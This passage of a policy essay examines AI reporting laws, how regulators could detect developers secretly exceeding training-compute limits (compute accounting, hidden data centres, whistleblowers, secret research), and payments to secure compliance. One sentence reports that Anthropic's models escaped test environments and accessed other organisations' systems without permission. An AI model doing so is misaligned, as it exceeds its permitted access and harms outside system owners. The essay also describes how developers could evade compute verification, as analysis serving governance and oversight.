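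| New York RAISE Act | No routine check | As in California, plus false information in the disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for an uncorrected disclosure statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor whom the developer hires, from 2028 | As in New York | As in New York |
| White House accord | An auditor whom the developer hires | No definition | None |

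The three states excuse a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely believed something it had never checked could still be liable.

The state fines are very small relative to the largest developers' revenue. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. A developer with half of that, $50 billion a year, would take in enough to pay a $1 million fine in under eleven minutes and a $3 million fine in about half an hour. The EU's maximum fine for that developer would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue.

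Suppose an honest risk report would delay a new model by one week, and the model would add 5% to this developer's revenue. The delay would cost the developer about $48 million in sales. A $1 million state fine would not make lying unprofitable even if the developer were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would make lying unprofitable if the chance of being caught were above about 3.2%. This treats all the lost sales as lost profit, which exaggerates the temptation to lie, but the state fine would still be far too small if only a tenth of those sales were profit.

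For a developer with revenue just above $500 million, the same week's delay would cost about $480,000. A $1 million fine would outweigh that cost if the probability of detection were above 48%. The state penalties are therefore better suited to the smallest companies they cover than to those with the most powerful models. A well-funded start-up with few customers could train a model above 10²⁶ operations and make a false statement about its risks. All three laws forbid such a statement, but the fines in the table wouldn't apply if the start-up's revenue were below the threshold.

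Legislators had considered larger penalties. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded amendments that cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. Morrison Foerster describes a similar cut in New York, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Even $30 million would have been less than the cost of the week's delay in the example.

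A developer could lose much more if a government kept its models off the market. The Commission can now do this in the EU, and the US government did something similar in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on security before making them available. This shows a much stronger threat than a fine, although the government wasn't punishing a false report. Like a conditional payment, income from sales recurs and a government can stop it.

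### A usable record, or paperwork?

The best argument for the current rules is that they make developers commit publicly to specific claims. If a company publishes a framework and an employee later leaks evidence that it ignored its own tests, a state attorney general can compare that evidence with a written promise. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) extends this argument to the voluntary accord. The Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that broke its public commitments, and a record of its controls and audits could help a court tell negligence from an accident.

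The rules also allow for changes in the technology. The National Law Review argues that a law prescribing every safeguard could soon be out of date, whereas an auditor can test whatever controls a company currently uses. Developers do sometimes report embarrassing facts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had got out of test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. This is encouraging, but the owners of those systems might have discovered the intrusions anyway. A training run inside the developer's own data centre has no outside victim who might notice it.

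The argument against the rules is that they make vague promises safer than precise ones. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if a model passes three of five tests for carrying out cyberattacks, and another promises to "take appropriate measures". Each developer's model passes four tests, and both continue training. The first has broken its framework and risks a fine, while the second may well receive a clean audit. The first developer's lawyers will probably recommend the vaguer wording the next year. Companies may similarly have responded to Sarbanes-Oxley by shifting towards conduct that its certificates didn't cover.

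New York may limit this problem by requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail", and readers can see when a framework is empty. The duty to report on internal use is weaker because it covers only "any assessment" that the developer makes, so a company that assesses less has less to report.

For training restrictions, the critics have the stronger case at present. An audit can establish that a company followed its own procedures, but none of these regimes sets a limit on training for the auditor to check against. These reporting and audit rules would be more useful if a government adopted such a limit, since developers would then have to make a definite claim about it that could be false. Even then, the Illinois attorney general might have to sue to see the parts of the audit that the developer had redacted. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model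 is in use and for five years afterwards, so the evidence should still exist.

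## What could contradict a false report about AI training?

Suppose a government capped training compute and banned research into more efficient training methods, and a developer certified each year that it had obeyed both rules. The certificate could be false in three ways:

- The developer trained a large model in a declared data centre but reported less compute than it used (an understated run).
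- It trained the model in a data centre that it had not declared (a hidden data centre).
- It ran small experiments to improve its training methods (secret research).

These violations require very different amounts of computing capacity. Researchers often measure capacity in H100s, after a widely used Nvidia chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations (FLOP), the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Secret research may need only eight H100s.

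### Understated runs

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, uses a lot of electricity, and produces code, logs and saved copies of the model. The developer can delete or forge its own records, so the most useful evidence comes from equipment or people it does not control.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a check called compute accounting. The developer keeps a record of what its chips did, and a verifier confirms the entries and adds up the chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a forbidden run.

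A developer could pad the register by claiming that a harmless job took twice as long as it did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests attaching power meters or other sensors to the chips, because a padded job would look unnecessarily slow or use more electricity than it should. But electricity use gives only an imprecise measure of the number of operations, because the relationship depends on the type of work, the chip's clock speed and even the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

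In a large data centre, even a small error in a verifier's estimate could hide a large training run. If the estimate of the work done by 100,000 H100s could be wrong by 5%, a developer could hide the work of 5,000 chips. Those chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months, and 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty mentioned earlier, in six days.

The verifier can test whether the declared training happened by re-running parts of it. The verifier picks random segments of the run, starts from the model saved at the beginning of each, and repeats the training to see if it produces approximately the model saved at the end. If 5% of the segments are false, checking sixty gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A developer might still be able to construct records that pass without doing the training, so the verifier would need further tests for forgeries.

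Re-running cannot show that the developer did nothing else. A developer that declared the first half of a run and hid the second would pass every check, and the verifier would have to notice the missing chip-hours to catch it, so the two methods work best together. Re-running also needs a data centre that both sides trust with the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

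Workload classification uses patterns in power consumption or data traffic to distinguish training from inference, the use of a finished model. It needs less access to secrets, but a government could disguise one as the other. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when many groups train a model together. This would make a forbidden training run impractical, but it wouldn't provide evidence of one.

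Hardware could also produce signed records of the code, data and model that each chip used. The developer wouldn't have to reveal these immediately. It could first hand over a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string computed from a file, which a verifier can later use to check that the file the developer reveals is the original. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, see potential for a rapid rollout using security features that some leading chips already have.

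*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is much less confident in those features. It notes that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each because of a hardware flaw would cost $120 billion. Separate devices on the network cables would be easier to inspect and replace, but they could monitor only the data that passes between chips.

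Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and look for cables that bypass a meter, but they cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. Harack and colleagues think frequent full inspections are infeasible because there are millions of AI chips in the world. They suggest one thorough inspection of each data centre, followed by random visits and checks after maintenance.

### Hidden data centres

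All of the checks above start with a known building. To find an unknown one, a verifier has to look for its electricity use, its cooling equipment, the chips that went into it, or the people who built it.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how visible facilities of different sizes would be to outsiders if their owners made no effort to hide them. The table combines these descriptions with the time each facility would need to reach two training limits, again at 40% of full speed.

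| Size in H100s | Power | What an outsider might see | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of this size | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months | 8 years |

The chance of finding a hidden data centre therefore depends heavily on the legal limit on training compute. To exceed 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, a developer would need about 7,900 H100s, which is close to the size satellites can detect. Exceeding 10²⁵ would take about 790, and exceeding 10²⁴ only 79, which would fit in the container.

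The evidence that satellites can detect data centres is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are also weak evidence, because a steady 10 MW load could come from a paper mill, a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine instead.

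Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be hard to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater facility might be almost invisible once running. But its owner would need fabrication yards and cable-laying ships, which other governments could watch. An ordinary industrial building would be an easier hiding place because deliveries and staff would attract no attention.

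Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the equipment and memory they require, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. They would then have to search only for chips that owners already had when the agreement began.

That initial search would be large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. They think further work could account for much of the remainder but would still leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is.

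A developer might not need to put all its chips in one place. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could train a model together, and Harack and colleagues assume that such distributed training will lose little efficiency. Splitting the run makes each building harder to spot, but it also leaves more buildings to find and more people who could reveal the project.

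Investigators who have a suspicious address still need permission to enter. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. Scher suggests using this rule as a model for AI, though he notes that no member has ever demanded such an inspection.

### Employees, interviews and spies

People can reveal any of the three violations, but the number who know about each one varies greatly. For an understated training run, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists researchers, engineers, the staff who manage the computers, and the officials who ordered the violation. A hidden data centre would also involve builders, suppliers, security guards, and finance and procurement staff. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini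 named 1,254.

If 287 people each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them reported it. With five people, the chance would be 5%. These figures are optimistic because people in a real conspiracy may not act independently, and those at HealthSouth did not.

Paying whistleblowers for information can make it more likely that someone exposes a false report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Scher reports that it has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. For secret AI projects, he also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which may matter more than money to someone reporting their own government.

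Rewards can attract false accusations, so the verifier should pay only after confirming the allegation independently. It also has to protect its sources. One proposal in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is for all relevant employees to make regular visits of equal length to an office the verifier controls. The employer could not then identify the whistleblower from who went or how long they stayed.

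Interviews can help even if the employee knows nothing about a violation. An engineer might notice that the developer's declaration leaves out a job she ran in March. Interviewers can also compare employees' accounts, though this works less well if the developer chooses whom they meet. Scher suggests lie detectors as an additional screen but acknowledges that scientists have not established their reliability.

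Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages or break into computers without the developer's cooperation. But they may be reluctant to use what they learn, because revealing the evidence could expose how they got it. That would lower the detection probability even if their evidence was good.

All these methods will weaken if AI systems replace human researchers. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Someone would still have to order the work and maintain the computers, but a project that once employed hundreds of potential whistleblowers might employ only a few.

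### Secret research

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pre-training innovations used in two openly released models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pre-training is the initial and usually most expensive stage of training. For each innovation, Barnett estimated how much computation the original paper's experiments used and how powerful their hardware was. By these estimates, researchers limited to the equivalent of eight H100 chips could have developed about half of the innovations.

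A cap on total computation at the level used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would also have allowed about half. Scher puts this level at roughly 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in less than four days. The 2017 experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, used even less, about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight older chips. Eight H100s could do that much in an afternoon.

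Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no computation in total, because they were faster ways to do mathematically equivalent work and researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training across machines, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett's figures could be too low or too high. They leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so each innovation took more compute than they show. But the researchers had little reason to save compute, and might have managed with less under a cap. The study also excludes proprietary models and innovations in later stages of training, so half is only a rough guide.

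The computation needed for research is also growing. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year, while hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold. If those trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. Secret research would then be easier to notice, but from outside, 1,000 H100s can still be mistaken for a hospital's air conditioning.

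Scher considers a cluster of eight H100 chips "effectively undetectable". A company's certificate that it has done no forbidden research is therefore close to an unsupported promise, unless someone who knows about the work comes forward. A certificate that the company has done no large training run is much easier to contradict.

A cap on large runs would still not be a substitute for a ban on research. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that requires 10²⁵ FLOP today would require 10²⁴ in a little over two years. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek reported training in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for a version of Llama 3.1 that performed no better, though some people doubt DeepSeek's figure.

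A government that capped only large runs would have to keep lowering the cap to restrict the same capabilities. Each reduction would bring smaller data centres under the rule, until a prohibited run could fit in a building that satellites cannot distinguish from its neighbours. A research ban could slow this if people obeyed it, but compliance would be very hard to check.

Inspectors might detect secret research when someone tries to use it. Researchers may need a large cluster to find out whether an idea is useful, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some important innovations help much more at large scale. Scher proposes that inspectors review the training code on declared clusters for methods that nobody had published before the ban. They could also test new models for unexplained gains in ability, though he regards such gains only as a reason to investigate.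 Neither check would detect a method that a developer both invented and used in hidden data centres.

A research ban might still work fairly well against people who dislike breaking the law. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level. He calls this speculative, and the effect would depend on people believing that governments would enforce the ban.

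### How ready are the checks?

Four studies, published between 2024 and 2026, assess what governments could use soon.

| Study | Available quickly | Not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Physical inspections | Most other methods, which need years of research |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, July 2025 | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Methods based on hardware, which a cheat could probably evade for now |
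| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Methods based on personnel, as a supplement | Reliable checks on computation in data centres, which they expect to be possible after five years of serious effort |
| Scher, June 2026 | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence and signed attestations | Most monitoring of how chips are used |

The four studies agree that governments could not yet rely on technical checks alone, but they are not fully independent, because Scher helped write three of them.

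Researchers disagree about how quickly the technology could improve. Harack and colleagues think governments might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that precise monitoring might require millions of sensors, and that the most thorough network monitors would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around their chips. The longer estimates seem more realistic for a complete system. A simple meter might be ready in months, but a government would also need tested methods for interpreting its readings when a skilled opponent is trying to mislead it.

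The other disagreement is about how much to rely on evidence from people. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Harack and colleagues think evidence from personnel is too unreliable for an agreement to depend on. These views are compatible, because the best available way to find secret projects may still miss most of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes a middle position, treating programmes that gather evidence from personnel as useful immediately but their effectiveness as unclear.

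### Which false report is most likely to be caught?

None of these studies measures how likely any of the three violations is to be detected, so this ranking is a judgement based on the evidence each violation leaves.

A false report is probably most likely to be exposed if it greatly understates a training run in a declared data centre. The verifier knows where to look, hundreds of people may know what happened, and unaccounted-for chip-hours could contradict the report even if everyone stayed silent. But current laws don't require power meters or re-running.

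Hidden data centres come next, but the chance of finding them varies widely with size. Governments would probably find an unconcealed facility of 10,000 H100s if they looked, but they could easily miss a container with 100. The order could reverse at the extremes, since a hidden facility with 100,000 H100s might be easier to find than a declared run that the developer understated by 5%.

Secret research is the least likely to be caught. It can involve a handful of people and a machine that fits in an office, and it may leave no outside evidence until someone uses the results in a large model.

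*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that a rational cheater will pick whichever of these options is least likely to be detected, so an agreement is only about as reliable as its weakest check. Better meters in declared data centres would add little if a developer could move the same training run to an unmarked warehouse. If the agreement also bans research, the weakest check is whichever one might detect a few people doing that research on eight chips.

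## Could payments hold back AI training, and who would pay?

A large payment could in principle make up for weak checks, because a developer with more to lose will accept less risk of getting caught. Current rules for AI developers don't use payments this way. Some proposals would offer states a share of AI's benefits in return for accepting limits. For companies, the closest existing example is an American subsidy for chip factories, which the government can take back.

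### Sharing AI's benefits with states

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines "benefit sharing" as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to what AI produces. A leading country could share the inputs to AI, such as computing power and data, give access to finished models, or hand over some of the profits.

Many supporters of benefit sharing don't want to attach training limits to it. Some want to help poorer countries grow, or to support workers whose jobs AI takes over. Others want poorer countries to be able to build and regulate AI themselves. Dennis and colleagues warn that strict conditions, such as a ban on developing competing models, could defeat the last of these goals, and a cap on training is a similar condition.

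Other proposals do make the benefit conditional. Dennis and colleagues describe a "Grand Bargain" modelled on Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. The United States would share AI with countries that committed to safe development and kept high-risk models away from outsiders. In another version, a leading country promises lagging countries a share of its future AI profits, so they have less reason to start risky programmes of their own.

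Whether the payer can withdraw a benefit depends on its form. A company can cut off access to a model it hosts overnight, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Some benefits also make a breach easier. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, tempting a follower to race when it would otherwise have stayed out. Money or medical software would be a safer payment than training methods.

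The recipient also takes a risk, because if a country gives up its own AI programme and the promised benefits then stop, it may depend more on foreigners than before. A country that fears this will ask for more, as the island does when the mainland's parliament might cancel the payments.

### Chips as the payment

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding member states mainly with access to chips. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft agreement would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Normally, members could buy AI chips and the coalition would refuse sales to anyone else.

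Chips suit this purpose better than Radama's muskets did. Chips are typically useful for only a few years, so a member needs a steady supply. Members also have to keep large clusters in monitored facilities, so a country that accepts the payment also admits inspectors.

The draft is more cautious about chipmaking equipment, because a country could join, build its own factories and then leave once it no longer needed the coalition. Every member of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would therefore have to approve sales of this equipment.

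Ending the chip supply would not switch off the chips a country already had. The draft requires a departing member to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but a country that has decided to race may refuse. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which new chips stop working unless several countries keep renewing their approval. Finding a country in breach could then end its forbidden training as well as its payment.

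This offer is weakest for the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. American companies design most AI chips and China is building its own supply chain, so neither country would join mainly to receive chips. Each would instead gain the other's restraint. Either could resume training, but that would bring back the danger both were trying to avoid, so threatening to do so is less credible than threatening to stop payments.

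Executive Council members would pay for the coalition's regular budget. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would charge all members on a scale derived from their UN contributions. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which proposed the coalition, also wants richer members to share poorer members' costs and give them access to computing clusters. Countries outside the coalition could face import bans on their AI services, so staying out would cost them money.

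It might be cheaper to pay researchers than countries. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests funding safer research posts for former AI developers, which would also make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, did something similar for Soviet nuclear researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. Paying them $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year. Some might take the money and continue forbidden work in secret, but a full-time job elsewhere would make that harder.

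### The CHIPS Act clawback

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidises semiconductor production in the United States. Congress attached conditions to keep the money from helping recipients expand in rival countries such as China. NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) sets out the detailed rules.

For ten years after an award, a recipient may not make a significant deal that materially expands its chipmaking in a "foreign country of concern". It can keep existing factories there that make older chips and add capacity for older chips that mainly serve the local market. A separate condition restricts joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign organisations.

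Under these rules, the recipient reports plans instead of regularly certifying compliance. It must notify the Commerce Department of any planned deal that might count as a forbidden expansion, even if it thinks an exception applies. Its chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify the notice. The department can also start a review itself, based on information from anyone. It has 90 days to reach an initial decision, not counting time spent waiting for information, and the company then has 14 days to ask it to reconsider. If the department rules against the deal in its final decision, the company must abandon it. Within 45 days, a senior executive must sign a letter confirming that it has done so, with criminal penalties for a false statement.

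A company that goes ahead anyway owes the government its entire award. The department may waive some or all of the debt if the company accepts and keeps a "mitigation agreement". That lets the department penalize minor breaches less than major ones, but it also gives the department an easy way to excuse a breach.

The clawback gives companies more reason to comply in the last years of an agreement. A company that breaks the rule in the ninth year still risks everything it has received, whereas a company on yearly payments would risk only the few that remain. The United States can also sue for the money in its own courts, which the mainland could not do with the island.

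Even so, the rule was hard to write. The department defined a material expansion as raising an existing factory's capacity by more than 5%, which seemed to exempt new factories. A later notice in the Federal Register revised the definition. A forbidden factory would be easy to notice because it is large and takes years to build, but an AI developer can break a training limit inside a data centre it already owns.

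Intel's award shows how a payer can change the conditions when its priorities change. In August 2025 the US government dropped the project milestones in Intel's funding deal and paid about $5.7 billion early (Reuters, *Intel amends CHIPS Act deal with US Commerce Department*, 2025). It also took a stake of about 10% in Intel (Fortune, 2025). GovCon Wire put the government's total investment at $11.1 billion and said the deal would remove clawback and profit-sharing terms from earlier grants. But Intel (2025) told investors that limits on foreign expansion still applied, and that it might have to repay some or all of its awards if it broke them. So the clawbacks the government gave up were probably attached to other conditions.

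Owning part of Intel gives the government a reason to overlook a breach. If it recovered $11.1 billion and Intel's market value fell by the same amount, the government's shares would lose about $1.1 billion, which is a fairly small deterrent. The political damage could be a larger one, because the government has publicly tied itself to the company's success.

The same sum would do little to restrain an AI developer. At d = 0.9, the threat of repaying $11.1 billion a year later deters a breach worth up to $10 billion if detection is certain, but only up to $1 billion if the chance of detection is one in ten.

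### What would it cost to pay a company?

Suppose a developer could make an extra $50 billion a year by secretly training a forbidden model. This figure is illustrative, but it is half of Benjamin Todd's estimate of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. The table uses the same formula as the cod example, with d = 0.9.

| Detection probability | Yearly payment if detection ends the breach | Yearly payment if the breach can continue |
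|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 billion | $56 billion |
| 0.5 | $11 billion | $61 billion |
| 0.1 | $56 billion | $106 billion |
| 0.01 | $556 billion | $606 billion |

The lower payments are more realistic for a company, because its own government can order it to stop using a forbidden model. A foreign state would probably keep using one, so it would need the higher payments.

If the detection probability were 0.1, paying OpenAI and Anthropic $56 billion each would cost about $111 billion a year, ten times the US government's total investment in Intel. That is more than the two companies' combined revenue in Todd's estimate, so even a 100% tax on their sales could not have covered it, and the money would have to come from taxpayers. If the payer also wrongly accused an honest developer in 2% of years, the payment to each company would rise to $82 billion.

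The true gain from cheating might be less than $50 billion. A developer that obeyed the limit could still sell its existing models, so only the extra profit from cheating counts. Secrecy also makes that profit harder to earn, because if the developer sold a much better model, customers and inspectors would wonder how it was trained. The developer could use the model internally or say a permitted method produced its abilities, but it would probably earn less that way.

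Instead of paying a domestic company to give up profits from training, a government can more cheaply ban the training and threaten to stop the company's legal sales, much as the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026. Suppose a developer makes $20 billion a year in profit from permitted models. The threat of losing this income would deter a breach worth $50 billion if the chance of detection were above about 28%. If the chance were one in ten, the developer would need to be making $56 billion a year in legal profits for the threat to deter it.

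### A trained model cannot be untrained

Ending a payment doesn't remove the model. A developer can copy the finished weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and nobody can be certain that it has deleted every copy. If the model itself is dangerous, the payer has already lost what it was paying for, and saving next year's $56 billion does little to make up for that.

A bond would increase what the developer stands to lose from a breach, though forfeiting it would not undo the breach. At a detection probability of 0.1, deterring a breach worth $50 billion a year would take a bond of $556 billion. A company worth $1 trillion would have to pledge more than half its shares, and it might need to pledge extra because news of a breach could reduce their value. If the detection probability were 0.5, a bond of $111 billion would be enough.

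Withholding chips addresses the harm more directly, because a developer needs chips to run a model as well as to train it. But running a model can take far fewer chips than training it, so this works best if the coalition already controls most chips. Scher and colleagues want to stop training before anyone has built a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments would also have to monitor what people do with finished models, which would be more intrusive.

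### New entrants and rivals

If a government offered $56 billion a year to anyone who could break the limit, people who had never planned to train a large model would apply, which is the same problem as the island buying more trawlers before negotiations. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in a year takes about 790 H100s, which would cost about $25 million at the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues give. A convincing applicant would also need skilled staff, but the possible return would still far exceed the expense.

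The payer could restrict payments to developers that had trained large models before a cut-off date. Later entrants would then have no payment to lose, so they would have to be restrained in another way. The best option is to control the chip supply. The MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the leading AI processors. China is trying to develop its own capacity for each step, so this control may weaken.

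Competition from developers outside the agreement can also make restraint more expensive. Suppose a payer fixes the yearly payment at $150 billion and a breach could continue after detection. At a detection probability of 0.1, the payment deters a breach worth up to $71 billion a year to the developer. If a rival's progress makes the forbidden model 20% more valuable each year, a gain of $50 billion rises to $72 billion in two years, which is more than the payment can deter. The payer could link the payment to the gain, but the developer could then exaggerate it, as the island could.

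Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that members might abandon the agreement if they discovered an outside project and were not sure they could stop it. Its main answer is to keep chips away from outsiders, so that they progress more slowly and members have less reason to leave.

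### A payer with reasons to look away

A payer may not want to find a breach. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the whole Executive Council must consent to a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. With only the United States and China on the council, either could block an inspection of its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* has a 15-member council that decides by majority, so no single country could block an inspection of its territory.

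The coalition draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries investigate independently. Members could also respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. As with Kosoko's allowance, it would then be hard to tell the effect of the payment from the effect of the threat of force.

A government may also depend on the developer it is supposed to punish. It might use the developer's models in its army or own shares in the developer, as the American government does in Intel. The United States had a similar interest when it kept supplying oil to North Korea despite North Korea's cheating. One remedy is to stop payments automatically unless an independent body certifies compliance each year. The payer could not then let a breach pass by doing nothing, but a deadlock within that body would also stop payments to an honest developer.

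### Limits set by breakout time

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to keep the country's breakout time, the time it would need to get a bomb, to at least a year so that other governments could respond if it broke the deal. Governments could also choose the limits for AI this way, by restricting models, chips and research so that even a skilled team that ignored the rules would need several years to reach a dangerous capability.

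A longer breakout time gives investigators more chances to find a project before it succeeds, and it delays the reward for cheating. Suppose a finished forbidden model is worth $500 billion, which is the present value of $50 billion a year at d = 0.9. The developer collects its yearly payment while it works in secret. Each year there is a one-in-ten chance that someone discovers the project and stops it, and the payments also end when the model is finished. The payment needed to deter the developer from starting is:

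| Years needed to finish the model | Yearly payment |
|---|---|
| 1 | $45 billion |
| 3 | $35 billion |
| 5 | $27 billion |
| 10 | $11 billion |

This is also the best reply to the objection that nobody can untrain a model, because it gives governments time to act before the model exists.

Scher and colleagues considered a drastic version in which governments would get rid of existing AI chips and the factories that make them. A country might then take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of current AI. Their draft would instead keep chips in known facilities, where other countries could disable them, and let the coalition cap yearly chip production.

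Breakout time is harder to estimate for AI than for a bomb. A capable model can help its developer build the next one, so the last stage could go much faster than the earlier ones, whereas having half the enriched uranium does not speed up making the other half. If governments want at least a year's warning but think their estimate could be three times too long, they should aim for an estimated breakout time of three years. That might mean deleting some existing models, whose owners would want compensation.

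Better training methods would shorten the time further. Suppose a hidden cluster would need ten years to train a forbidden model with today's methods. If the computation needed keeps falling threefold each year, its owner could wait a little over two years, train for eleven months and finish in about three years altogether. A long breakout time therefore depends on restricting research, and that restriction is the hardest to check.

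### How far can inducements go?

The best argument for relying on inducements is that most countries would give up very little by complying. Suppose a country with no leading AI company could gain $200 million a year by breaking the limit. At a detection probability of 0.1, benefits worth $422 million a year would give it enough reason to comply, even if it could keep breaking the limit after being caught. Access to computing clusters might be worth that much to the country while costing the coalition less. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers members the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, has 191 parties.

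Governments that take the danger seriously could afford even the large payments. Paying five developers about $106 billion each would cost $528 billion a year, roughly half a percent of world output. But inducements failed to keep some countries from building nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel built them without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. An AI agreement could likewise attract nearly every country except the few that most wanted to break it.

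For the leading developers, the arithmetic supports the view that payments can only supplement verification. If detection ends the breach, raising the probability of detection from 1% to 10% cuts the payment to a single developer by $500 billion a year. A payer could spend $100 billion of that on inspectors, sensors and rewards for whistleblowers and still be far better off. The offer of chips also fits this view, because members have to accept monitoring to use them.

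A third view is that countries that fear the training will need little or no payment to forgo it. Scher and colleagues call the race to superintelligence "lose-lose" and think any advantage from cheating is an illusion. Suppose a country values a forbidden model at $500 billion but sees a 1% chance that training it would cause a catastrophe costing the country $50 trillion. The expected loss is also $500 billion, so the country expects no net gain from cheating, however unlikely it is to be caught.

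This argument works less well for companies. If the same catastrophe wiped out a developer worth $1 trillion, a 1% chance of it would cost shareholders only $10 billion on average. The MIRI Technical Governance Team makes a similar point about firms outside the agreement, which could keep the profits if they succeeded but would not pay for the damage they did to everyone else. A company's leaders might still hold back out of fear for their own lives.

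Even a government or executive who believes the danger is real may keep training a model if a rival seems likely to build the same one anyway. Scher and colleagues cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen even without him. Such a person needs convincing evidence that rivals have stopped, and a payment doesn't provide it. Scher and colleagues also judged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.
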